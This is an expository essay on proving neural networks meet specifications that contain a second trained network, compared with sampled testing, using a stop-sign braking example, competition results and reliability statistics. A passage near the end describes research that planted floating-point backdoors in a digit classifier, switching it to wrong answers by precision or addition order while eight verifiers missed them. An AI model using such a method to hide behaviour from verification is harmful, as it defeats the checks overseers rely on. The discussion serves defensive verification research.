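# Proof over all inputs versus sampled testing when the specification is a learned model

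## The question and the terms it needs

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program, a circuit or a neural network meets a written specification. A verifier for neural networks takes a network, a set of inputs and a property. It either proves that the property holds on every input in the set or returns an input on which the property fails. Testing runs the network on a finite sample of inputs and counts the failures. For a network that reads camera images, testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible images, while a proof can cover an infinite set of them.

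A proof needs a property in mathematical form, and for many neural network tasks nobody can write one. Some researchers have responded by putting a second neural network inside the property. The proof still covers every input, but the property now only approximates the intended one, because the second network is trained from data and makes mistakes. It is not obvious whether such a proof deserves more trust than a good test.

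### A car, a stop sign and a second network

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe a car under the control of a network *f*. It takes an image from the front camera and outputs one of four commands: left, right, accelerate or decelerate. People want the car to brake as soon as a stop sign comes into view. To state this, the engineers train a second network *g*, which takes the same image and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign and "no" otherwise. The property then fits on one line:

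> for every image *x*: if *g*(*x*) = yes, then *f*(*x*) = brake

Network *g* does not steer anything. Its only job is to give "stop sign" a meaning that a verifier can work with.

The alternative would be to write that meaning down directly. A verifier treats an image as a list of numbers, the brightness of each pixel in each colour. A formula for "this image contains a stop sign" would have to be true of the lists that come from signs near and far, tilted, faded or half hidden by a branch, and false of the lists that come from red balloons. Xie and colleagues point out that anyone who had such a formula could use it as a detector and would not need machine learning. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) makes the same point about correctness in general.

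This argument rules out a complete definition but still allows useful partial properties, which make up most of what researchers have verified so far. The best known is robustness, which requires every image within a small distance ε of a given image to get the same output as that image. Its formula compares lists of numbers without defining what the images depict. Other properties are easy to write because the inputs already have a meaning. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes ACAS Xu, a benchmark built on aircraft collision avoidance, whose network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the relative speeds. One of its properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in. That situation can be specified with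 intervals on the five numbers, whereas no set of intervals on pixel values picks out the images of stop signs.

The tools were developed around properties of this simpler sort. VNN-LIB is the de facto standard language for writing verifier queries. As Cordeiro and colleagues complain, its first version could refer to only one network at a time, so it could not express a rule that joins *f* and *g*. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) presents a more expressive query language for the standard. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still lists the limited expressivity of properties among the current challenges.

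An older approach avoids the problem by specifying the whole vehicle instead of its perception module. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggested this in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, after asking what the specification of a module that tells humans from other objects could even be. Their example requires the vehicle to keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves. A 2018 survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, expresses that requirement in a single line of temporal logic. The approach works well for distances but helps less with stop signs, because "the car stops at stop signs" still mentions stop signs. A proof about the whole car also needs a model of the world that supplies the camera images, and if that model is learned from data, the proof again depends on a trained component. Seshia and colleagues accepted that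 engineers might still want a specification of the perception module for testing, and thought an inexact "likely specification" inferred from behaviour could be enough, an idea close to network *g*.

### What the specification can get wrong

The *system under check* is the network whose behaviour somebody wants to assure, here *f*. The *requirement* is what people want of the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Here, they want the car to brake whenever a stop sign stands in front of it. A *specification* is a checkable stand-in for the requirement. It takes an input and the system's output and accepts or rejects the pair. The rule above rejects a pair only when *g* outputs yes and the car does not brake. Because the rule contains a component trained from data, it is a *learned specification*, and *g* is what Xie and colleagues call a *specification network*.

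Specification and requirement can disagree in two directions. A *false acceptance* is a pair that the specification accepts and the requirement forbids. Suppose snow covers half of a sign, *g* outputs no, and *f* drives on. The image does not trigger the rule, so the rule accepts, although the car has just run a stop sign. A *false rejection* is a pair that the specification rejects and the requirement allows. Suppose a bus carries an advertisement with a picture of a stop sign, *g* outputs yes, and *f* rightly drives on. The rule rejects. Here are all the cases in which *f* drives on:

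| Stop sign ahead | Output of *g* | Specification | Requirement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | yes | rejects | forbids | correct rejection |
| yes | no | accepts | forbids | false acceptance |
| no | yes | rejects | allows | false rejection |
| no | no | accepts | allows | correct acceptance |

If *f* brakes, the rule accepts and the requirement is met, whatever *g* outputs. A miss by *g* therefore causes a false acceptance only when *f* fails on the same image, so it matters whether the two networks tend to miss the same signs. Xie and colleagues advise training *g* on a different dataset from *f*, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. They also imagine that a regulator or a certification body such as Germany's TÜV might supply specification networks as references.

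Some false acceptances come from the rule rather than from *g*. A network that brakes on every image satisfies the rule for any *g*. Strictly, the requirement also rules out braking without cause, so the specification needs a second rule to cover that. In the opposite case, *g* never outputs yes, so no image triggers the rule and every *f* satisfies it, including one that always accelerates. A proof that *f* satisfies the rule is then a *vacuous guarantee*.

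An *exhaustive guarantee* is a proof that the specification accepts the system's output for every input in a stated *input domain*. The verifier constructs this proof by treating the arithmetic of *f* and *g* as one large set of constraints. The domain is part of the claim because "every image" could mean every possible setting of the pixels or every image within a small distance of one photograph, which are very different guarantees. An input in the domain on which *f* violates the specification is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to rule out the guarantee.

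*Sampled testing* checks finitely many inputs and infers a failure rate. Write *O*(*x*) for the probability that the car meets image *x* on the road. The failure rate is then

> the sum of *O*(*x*) over all images *x* on which *f* fails

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a classifier's error in this way and equates it with the probability of failure on demand in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. If 3,000 independent draws from *O* produce no failure, one can claim with 95% confidence that this probability is below about 1 in 1,000, but not that it is zero. The bound no longer applies if the distribution of images from the road changes.

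### Where a trained component can sit

Network *g* appears in the condition of a rule. In 2020, Cheng, Huang and colleagues used a similar construction in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, for an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint. They trained a small classifier to recognise images in which the road bends to the right, and proved that on such images the network's output never steers the car to the far left. The proof assumed that the values inside the network stay within the range seen in training, which a monitor has to check while the car drives. They could not prove that the output never steers the car straight on. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lane, their classifier did little better than chance, because its input came from the last layers of the driving network, which had probably discarded the information.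 Xie and colleagues later described their own approach as the first of its kind, to the best of their knowledge. They added a general language in which several networks can appear in one formula.

A trained component can also define the input domain. If the domain is every possible setting of the pixels, the counterexamples tend to be worthless. Cheng and colleagues report that verification over the full pixel range always turned up images that experts rejected, for instance images without any texture. What one would like is a domain of the images that a car could plausibly meet, but nobody has a precise definition of that set. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to take small regions around each training example. A *learned domain* goes further and lets a model draw the boundary. With a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into an image,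 the claim becomes

> for every *z* in the allowed range: the specification accepts *f*'s output on the image *G*(*z*)

Xie and colleagues instead use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it. It rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so they restrict the check to images it rebuilds with an error of at most ε. Logically, restricting the inputs is just one more condition in the rule, but it deserves separate treatment because a mistake affects every property proved over that domain. If the generator cannot produce a stop sign at night, for example, "every input" excludes night-time signs in all of those proofs.

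The judgement of outputs is another place for a trained component. When the output is one of four commands, a rule can simply name the right one. When the output is a paragraph of text, something has to judge it. A harm classifier labels a chatbot's reply as harmful or harmless; a reward model, trained on human ratings, gives it a score. The specification then becomes

> for every prompt *x* in the domain: the judge's score for *f*(*x*) is at least τ

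where τ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The car could have a judge as well, for example a network trained on passengers' ratings that scores how smoothly *f* takes a bend. A later version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* notes that machine learning often states its aims as costs or rewards, where formal methods have traditionally used properties that are true or false. The threshold converts a score into a verdict. A false acceptance is then a bad output with a good score.

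Finally, the specification can be a whole reference network that the system must match. A manufacturer may trust a large driving network *r* and want to put a smaller network *f* into the car. The claim is that the outputs of *f* and *r* differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. Xie and colleagues tried this property and two others on images of handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a looser version that compares only the predicted classes. However, *f* has to copy the mistakes of *r* too, so if *r* drives past snow-covered signs, an *f* that brakes for them violates the specification.

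### Proof against which test

Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) contrasted testing and verification of machine learning models in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. A test that finds *n* failing inputs shows that at least *n* exist, whereas a security guarantee needs reason to believe that at most *n* exist. They also asked whether the guarantee should cover only natural inputs or also those an attacker crafts, and concluded that security calls for verification on the crafted ones.

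Goodfellow and Papernot were writing about robustness, where the specification stays close to the requirement by design. They explain that researchers keep the neighbourhood around each image small enough that human observers agree everything inside it belongs to the same class. Nobody has a comparable reason to trust *g* on every image. Once *g* is in the specification, it also matters what a test compares *f* with.

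Engineers can test *f* against the specification *g* by running both networks on a million unlabelled images and counting those where *g* outputs yes and *f* does not brake. This takes little effort because no person has to look at the images. They can also test *f* against human labels, by having people mark the images that show a stop sign and counting those where *f* does not brake. This takes a person's time for each image, and the labels contain errors too. Bensalem and colleagues note that two people may label the same image differently, and that no choice of classifier can remove the resulting error.

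An exhaustive guarantee is better evidence than a test against the specification, as long as the test images lie inside the domain of the proof, because both inherit every mistake of *g* but the proof checks every input in that domain. The test may still be the only feasible option. A test against human labels is harder to rank. It covers only a sample, but it checks the requirement itself, apart from the labellers' mistakes, whereas the proof checks *f* only against *g*. If *g* misses one sign in fifty, *f* may drive past those same signs without violating the specification.

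Does a proof that *f* satisfies a learned specification on every input in a stated domain justify more confidence that *f* meets the requirement than testing *f* against human labels would? The answer should depend on the domain, and on whether the danger is an error met by chance on the road or an attacker who searches for the one image in a billion on which *f* drives past a sign. A test on 3,000 labelled images gives almost no information about whether such an image exists. The proof rules the image out if it lies in the domain and *g* outputs yes on it, but if *g* outputs no, the proof is still valid and the attacker can still use the image.

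## How a network is proved to meet a specification that contains another network

A constraint solver takes a list of equations and inequalities over real numbers and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. To prove the stop-sign rule, the rule, the driving network *f* and the detector *g* must all be turned into one such list. Xie and colleagues show how to do this, and point out that it makes no logical difference how many networks the list describes or which of them belong to the specification.

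### From the rule to a list of constraints

Xie and colleagues write properties in a language they call NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. A property has a pre-condition, which restricts the inputs, then a series of assignments, which run the networks, and then a post-condition, which must hold afterwards. The stop-sign rule looks like this:

> pre-condition: *x*₁ = *x*₂
>
> assignments: *y*₁ ← *f*(*x*₁) and *y*₂ ← *g*(*x*₂)
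>
> post-condition: if *y*₂ = yes, then *y*₁ = brake

The pre-condition ensures that both networks receive the same image. The test for a stop sign must go in the post-condition, because a pre-condition can mention only inputs and "*g* detects a stop sign" describes an output. The format comes from Hoare logic, which computer scientists have used since 1969 to state what must be true before and after a program runs.

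The property holds if the pre-condition and the assignments together imply the post-condition for all values of the variables. Nobody can try all values, so the solver receives the opposite claim:

> the pre-condition holds, the assignments hold, and the post-condition fails

If some values satisfy this negated formula, they include an image on which *g* outputs yes and *f* does not brake, which is a counterexample. If no values satisfy it, the rule holds on every input. The property therefore holds exactly when the negated formula is unsatisfiable. (Theorem 1 in the extended version of the paper has "satisfiable" here. This is a misprint, since the background section of the same version has it the right way round.)

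The assignments still contain whole networks, which the solver cannot read. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer and then applies a simple function to the sum. In the networks of Xie and colleagues this function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. With *Y* for the sum and *X* for the neuron's output, one neuron becomes three constraints:

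> *Y* = *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*X*ₙ
>
> if *Y* ≤ 0, then *X* = 0
>
> if *Y* > 0, then *X* = *Y*

Here *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the outputs of the previous layer and the *w*'s are the weights, which are fixed after training. Xie and colleagues write these constraints for every neuron of *f* and every neuron of *g*. They prove by induction over the layers that, for any given input, values satisfy a network's constraints exactly when they are the values its neurons take, so the constraints describe the network without approximation.

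"*f* brakes" means that the brake output is larger than the other three, so "*f* does not brake" means that at least one of the other three is at least as large as the brake output. The negated rule is then a single list of linear constraints and if-then choices, in which only the shared image and the post-condition connect *f* and *g*.

Xie and colleagues built their prototype on Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. They extended it to read several networks at once, track which variable belongs to which network, and report counterexamples that involve more than one network. The solving core needed no substantial change.

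### A camera with one pixel

The whole procedure fits on a page if the image shrinks to a single number *x* between 0 and 1, which stands for how clearly a stop sign shows. Let *f* compute a brake score *s* = 2·max(0, *x* − 0.5) and brake when *s* exceeds 0.1. Let *g* compute *t* = max(0, *x* − 0.6) and output yes when *t* exceeds 0, that is, when *x* exceeds 0.6. Each network has one ReLU. The negated rule is

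> 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1
>
> *s* = 2·max(0, *x* − 0.5)
>
> *t* = max(0, *x* − 0.6)
>
> *t* > 0 (*g* outputs yes)
>
> *s* ≤ 0.1 (*f* does not brake)

Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, which gives four combinations. If the ReLU of *g* outputs zero, then *t* = 0, which contradicts *t* > 0, so two of the combinations are impossible. In the other two, *t* = *x* − 0.6, so *x* is above 0.6. If the ReLU of *f* outputs zero, *x* is at most 0.5. If it passes its input through, then *s* = 2*x* − 1 ≤ 0.1, so *x* is at most 0.55. Both contradict *x* > 0.6. The four combinations cover every possible *x*, so no input violates the rule.

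Now suppose that people want the car to brake from *x* = 0.5 onwards. Neither network has learned this.

| *x* | Output of *g* | *f* | Specification | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | no | drives on | accepts | allows |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | no | drives on | accepts | forbids |
| above 0.55, up to 0.6 | no | brakes | accepts | allows |
| above 0.6 | yes | brakes | accepts | allows |

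*f* fails from 0.5 to 0.55, entirely within the range that *g* misses, 0.5 to 0.6. The proof is correct, but the car still fails on a twentieth of the domain. If *x* is uniformly distributed, a test on 100 points with correct human labels would have about a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of these failures.

Moving the threshold of *g* changes what the solver returns. With a threshold of 0.52, it can return *x* = 0.54, where *f* really does fail, because *g* outputs yes and the brake score is only 0.08. With a threshold of 0.3, it can return *x* = 0.4, where *f* is right to drive on and *g* is mistaken. The solver cannot distinguish these counterexamples, so a person has to judge which network is wrong in each. With a threshold of 1, *g* never outputs yes in the domain, so the line *t* > 0 is unsatisfiable on its own and the solver reports a proof whatever *f* does.

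### The fifty proofs about traffic signs

Xie and colleagues tried their prototype on the handwritten digits of MNIST and on ten of the 43 kinds of sign in the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They checked three properties. The first requires *f* to output class *c* whenever *g*, a detector for *c*, detects it. This is the stop-sign rule with a classifier in place of the driving network. The second uses an autoencoder to restrict the check to realistic images and requires *f* to classify them confidently. The third requires two networks to compute nearly the same outputs.

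The networks were tiny. For the first property on traffic signs, *f* had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each and *g* had three of 5 neurons each. Xie and colleagues shrank the images to 16 × 16 pixels to keep verification tractable. They repeated every experiment with five differently trained sets of networks and, for the second and third properties, varied the thresholds. This produced 2,200 verification tasks, each limited to 30 minutes on a computer with 8 GB of memory.

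| Property | Tasks per collection | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If *g* detects class *c*, *f* outputs *c* | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | proved for every network |
| On realistic images, *f* is confident | 1,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| *f* and *g* differ by at most ε | 50 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The counterexamples are no surprise, because nobody had trained the networks to satisfy the properties. Xie and colleagues wanted to show that the method runs on existing tools and that the autoencoder makes counterexamples look more like real digits, and the experiments support both. The block of 50 proofs, the only ones in the evaluation, is odd. In the extended version of the paper, Xie and colleagues write that the low resolution of the images probably causes the networks to satisfy the property. In the conference version,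 they more specifically say they believe the property was "vacuously true" because *g* did not detect the class. All 50 proofs would then be vacuous guarantees, like a proof about the one-pixel camera with the threshold at 1.

Vacuity is probably the right diagnosis, although low resolution does not fully explain it. The paper's property has the pre-condition "true", so it covers every possible setting of the 256 pixels, including pure noise. A detector that only misses blurry signs would usually still output yes for some of these images, and *f* would have to agree with it on every one, however meaningless. On the digits, this agreement failed in every task that finished. All 50 proofs can be vacuous only if the detectors output no on every input. Training can produce such detectors quite easily. If each of ten classes makes up a tenth of the images, a detector that always outputs no is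 right 90% of the time.

Neither version of the paper reports the detectors' accuracy or how often they output yes, but Xie and colleagues published the networks and the code, so anyone can measure both. Two checks would catch the problem in future work. The first uses the solver to check whether any input in the domain makes *g* output yes, with *f* left out of the query. If no input does, the guarantee is vacuous. This check is necessary but not sufficient, because *g* might output yes only on noise. The second runs *g* on labelled photographs of stop signs and reports the share it detects. If *g* detects 2% of them, the guarantee is not vacuous, but it does not constrain *f* on the other 98%.

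### How large the networks can be

The one-pixel camera has four combinations of ReLU cases, and each additional hidden neuron doubles that number. The traffic-sign pair has 36 hidden neurons in *f* and 15 in *g*, so a solver that tried every combination would have to check 2⁵¹, about two quadrillion. The general problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

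Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by computing bounds. For the one-pixel camera, we can split the domain at 0.6. From 0.6 to 1, the brake score lies between 0.2 and 1, so *f* brakes everywhere. From 0 to 0.6, *t* is 0, so *g* never outputs yes. Checking these two pieces settles the question without considering the case in which the ReLU of *f* outputs zero. Real verifiers compute such bounds layer by layer. If the bounds on a piece are too loose to decide the property, the verifier splits the piece and tries again, which is called branch and bound.

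Researchers compare these tools every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools now seem to converge on combining branch and bound with bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving that the property held in 1,493 and finding counterexamples in 1,082.

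The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The traffic-sign classifier of Xie and colleagues had about 3,900 weights, if its layers were fully connected. The competition also included traffic-sign classifiers trained on the same German dataset, with up to 1.8 million parameters. People submitted the competition networks as problems, and a tool can still run out of time on them.

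Many of the domains are also small, which parameter counts do not show. In one problem set, MetaRoom, the question is whether a classifier of indoor objects keeps its answer when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, each pixel of an image changes by at most 1/255, and the organisers of the benchmark deliberately made the vision transformers shallow and narrow. Some problems cover the whole input space, but their networks have few inputs. Those in cersyve, a set about safety certificates for control systems, take two to six numbers. A proof of the stop-sign rule for all images would have to cover both a large network and a large domain of many dimensions, and none of the 2025 problems combines the two.

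Several of the problem sets already join one trained network to another, and one called cGAN comes closest to a learned specification. A generator takes a distance and four random numbers and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A discriminator then estimates the distance from the image, and the tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the distance requested. The discriminator serves as the specification network because nothing else in the problem defines the vehicle's distance in the image. However, the two networks are trained together adversarially, whereas Xie and colleagues advise training *g* separately. If both networks made the same errors in relating images to distance, the proof would still succeed. The joined networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters but only five inputs, each confined to a small range.

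Another set feeds a generator's output into a classifier. The generator takes a handwritten digit and produces slanted versions of it, and the tools must prove that the classifier labels all of them correctly. The trained generator therefore defines the set of inputs that the proof covers. The joined networks have 342,000 to 855,000 parameters, far more than those of Xie and colleagues. A third set, on the stability of a drone controller, replaces the drone's physics with a small network trained to approximate them, so its proofs are about the approximation.

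All three sets combine their networks into a single network, because the query format could refer to only one. The same method works for the stop-sign rule, where the combined network runs *f* and *g* side by side on the same image and returns both outputs. A standard verifier can then handle the query without treating the specification part of the network differently from the rest.

### What else has to be right

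Even if *g* is perfect and a verifier reports a proof, the guarantee depends on the verifier, the arithmetic in the car and the query.

A verifier is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running both networks on it, but a report of "proved" gives an outsider nothing to run. If two tools in the competition disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. A wrong proof that no other tool can refute usually goes unnoticed, so the competition now includes problems whose answers are known in advance. Every problem in one set, SoundnessBench, has a counterexample planted where the usual search methods have trouble finding it, so a tool that reports a proof there probably has a bug.

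In the main track of the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for three of the seven tools: 55 for SobolBox, 5 for NeuralSAT and 2 for CORA. The winner had none. SobolBox works by sampling, and its proofs are "high-confidence but unsound" according to its own description. A year earlier, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, recorded a problem in Marabou, the tool that Xie and colleagues had extended. On vision transformers, the commercial optimiser that Marabou uses could report that no solution existed when counterexamples were expected. The fault appeared on networks with softmax and bilinear operations, which Xie and colleagues did not use, so it gives no direct reason to doubt their results.

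Rounding is a separate problem. The constraints describe *f* with exact real numbers, but the computer in the car rounds after every operation, so its result depends on the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2²⁴. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented techniques that found inputs on which two verifiers were wrong because of rounding errors.

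In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used the effect to build a backdoor into a classifier for handwritten digits. They inserted a neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The neuron's output depends on the machine's precision or the order in which it adds, and that output determines whether the network switches to wrong answers. One of their networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, run with the PyTorch library on a graphics processor, scored 0.11% when it received the images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

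Szász and colleagues then gave the manipulated networks to eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest of three backdoors based on the order of addition. The latter did not activate in any of the environments they tried, but they argue that a sound verifier should still find it, since it is very hard to list every order that a complex system might use. Faster or more exact solvers would not help, because a verifier that computes with perfect precision proves a theorem about a network with exact arithmetic, while the network people actually run rounds its results.

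How much rounding errors matter depends on who built *f*. In the one-pixel camera, *g* outputs yes only above 0.6, where the brake score is already more than 0.2, and *f* needs only 0.1 to brake. Ordinary rounding errors, around the seventh digit, are too small to close that gap. The backdoors work only if somebody designs the network to amplify those errors. An honest manufacturer can therefore use the verifier to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error of the whole network. Against a dishonest supplier, Szász and colleagues think the most promising approach is to fix the environment completely, including precision, rounding and the order of operations, and make the verifier follow the same steps. They do not offer such a verifier. Rounding also affects *g*, even though *g* never runs in the car, because engineers measure its error rate on a computer that rounds,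 while the proof uses the exact version.

Rounding can also make a counterexample violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another, as Kaulen and colleagues found. When they rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth, the number of incorrect or unsupported results rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV.

To guard against bugs in the verifier, we can have it record its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. In the one-pixel camera example, when both ReLUs pass their input through, the constraints include *x* − 0.6 > 0 and 1.1 − 2*x* ≥ 0. Adding twice the first to the second gives −0.1 > 0, which is false, so no *x* satisfies both. The checker needs only the multipliers 2 and 1 for this combination, regardless of how the verifier found them, and it can do the sum in exact fractions. It must also confirm that the record covers every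 combination of cases. The record for a large network can be very long, but each step is just as simple to check.

Such a checker is still a program, but it is short enough to prove correct with traditional software verification methods. The NeuralSAT team has published *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), and Kaulen and colleagues name requiring checkable proofs from every tool in the competition as a long-term goal. Others instead verify the program that issues the guarantee. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites one example, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, which concerns robustness, a property whose specification contains no second network.

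A verified checker confirms that the list of constraints has no solution. Whoever wrote the list has to make sure that it describes the network in the car and the intended rule. In the competition's format, a query describes a counterexample, and the tool reports a proof if no input fits the description. If an engineer mistypes a bound so that some pixel must be both above 0.9 and below 0.1, no input can fit, so the tool will report a proof and the checker will confirm it.

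## What a proof over all inputs removes

Suppose network *g* outputs yes on every image that shows a stop sign and on no others. If a sound verifier proves the stop-sign rule, the car brakes on every image in the domain that shows a stop sign. Nobody has such a detector, but the assumption separates the benefit of checking every input from the problems with the specification.

A perfect *g* would help testers too, because it would replace the human labels. Testers would then be limited only by the number of images they can collect and run.

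### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that *f* fails on an image drawn at random from the road. If engineers draw *n* images independently, *f* passes all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes this probability tiny, so a clean run is evidence against a large *p*. The usual 95% bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run has only a 5% chance:

> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

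The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A bound ten times as strict takes ten times as many images, and the images have to be independent. An hour of video at ten frames per second contains 36,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they count as far fewer than 36,000 independent tests. If *f* fails on one image and the engineers retrain it, they should restart the count from zero, because the retrained network may fail on images that the old one got right.

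Even one failure in a billion images can be too many for a system that processes images all day. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing a strict requirement would take for an aircraft program that receives ten inputs per second. The requirement was at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Such a flight has 360,000 inputs, so the chance of failure on each can be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, testers would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies in parallel. To support the requirement with 95% confidence, they would need to run the program about three times as long without a failure.

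Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. In their model, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures. This observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion. Prior knowledge can shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge and not from the test. In one of their examples, someone who wants a median of a million hours to the first failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

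The aviation requirement of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating systems at its safety integrity level 4, but also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

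A proof replaces the 3/*n* with zero for the images in its domain, and it needs no test images at all.

### One image in a million

Suppose *f* brakes for every stop sign except when low sun, a wet windscreen and a particular angle coincide, which happens on one image in a million. A test on 10,000 random images misses this fault with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000, or about 0.99. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the engineers need about three million images. A fleet that processes a billion images a day would fail on about a thousand of them.

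Faults this rare are common in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error about once in 5,000 years of execution. They explain that testing reveals the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In a command and control system they analysed, the mean time to failure grew by a factor of 3.7 while the total test time grew by a factor of nearly 12.

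Butler and Finelli found the same pattern in a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. A neural network doesn't have separate bugs to remove one by one, but its remaining errors are probably also concentrated on rare images, because training puts more weight on common ones.

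A verifier does not depend on luck in this way, because its constraints don't include the probability of an image. In the one-pixel camera example, *f* brakes only when *x* exceeds 0.55. Suppose people want the car to brake above 0.549999, and *g* has exactly that threshold. Then *f* fails on an interval one millionth wide, which a random test would almost certainly miss. The solver still has four combinations of ReLU cases to consider, and in one of them it finds that *x* > 0.549999 and *x* ≤ 0.55 can both hold. Any number in between is a counterexample. The work would be the same if the interval were a thousand times wider. If the solver runs out of time, however, we don't learn whether a counterexample exists.

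Mangal, Nori and Orso argue in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that it might be reasonable to call a network robust if it lacks robustness only at very unlikely inputs. They also consider it highly unlikely that a trained network behaves correctly over its entire input space, because training is a random process. If they are right, verifiers will usually return counterexamples, as they did in almost all the experiments of Xie and colleagues. The drawback of requiring a proof is that one counterexample is enough to deny a guarantee to a network that might never fail on the road. But whether an input is unlikely depends on where people drive the car.

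### The same car on other roads

The bound from testing applies to the distribution *O* from which the engineers drew their images. Let *D* be the distribution that the car meets after it is sold, and suppose that no image is more than *w* times as probable under *D* as under *O*. Then

> failure rate under *D* = the sum of *D*(*x*) over all *x* on which *f* fails
>
> ≤ *w* × the sum of *O*(*x*) over the same images = *w* × failure rate under *O*

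After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound under *O* is 0.03%. With *w* = 100, the bound under *D* is 3%.

For example, suppose *f* misses every snow-covered sign. Such signs appear on 1 in 10,000 images where the engineers tested the car and on 1 in 100 where the customers live. The car has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests, and if it does, it will then fail on 1% of the customers' images. This is within the 3% bound but 33 times the 0.03% the engineers would have reported.

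Usually nobody knows *w*. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a product's reliability depends on its environment. For instance, the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. When they wrote, no one knew how to measure the stress of an environment well enough to predict reliability in one from tests in another. If customers encounter images that could not have appeared in the test, no finite *w* exists and the test gives no bound.

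None of this affects the proof. If *f* does not violate the rule on any image in the domain, there is nothing to sum, so the violation rate is zero under every distribution on that domain. The engineers therefore do not need to know *D*, and the result still holds if *D* changes every winter.

Testers can guard against some shifts. They could divide driving into 20 conditions, such as snow, fog and night, and test 10,000 images from each. If *f* passes every test, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.06% in all 20 conditions, and therefore in any mixture of them. (The bound for a single condition would be about 0.03%, but it is looser here because all 20 bounds have to hold together.) These 200,000 images cover a change in the mixture, but not a change within a condition, such as wet snow that sticks to the lettering when the test images had dry powder.

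### What better sampling can do

So far the engineers have tested images drawn at random. They can also look for failures with an adversarial search, in which they start from an image of a stop sign and change it step by step in the direction that lowers the brake score most. This often finds failures that random testing would miss for years, but it does not measure how often the car will encounter them. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some that it would have found from a different starting image.

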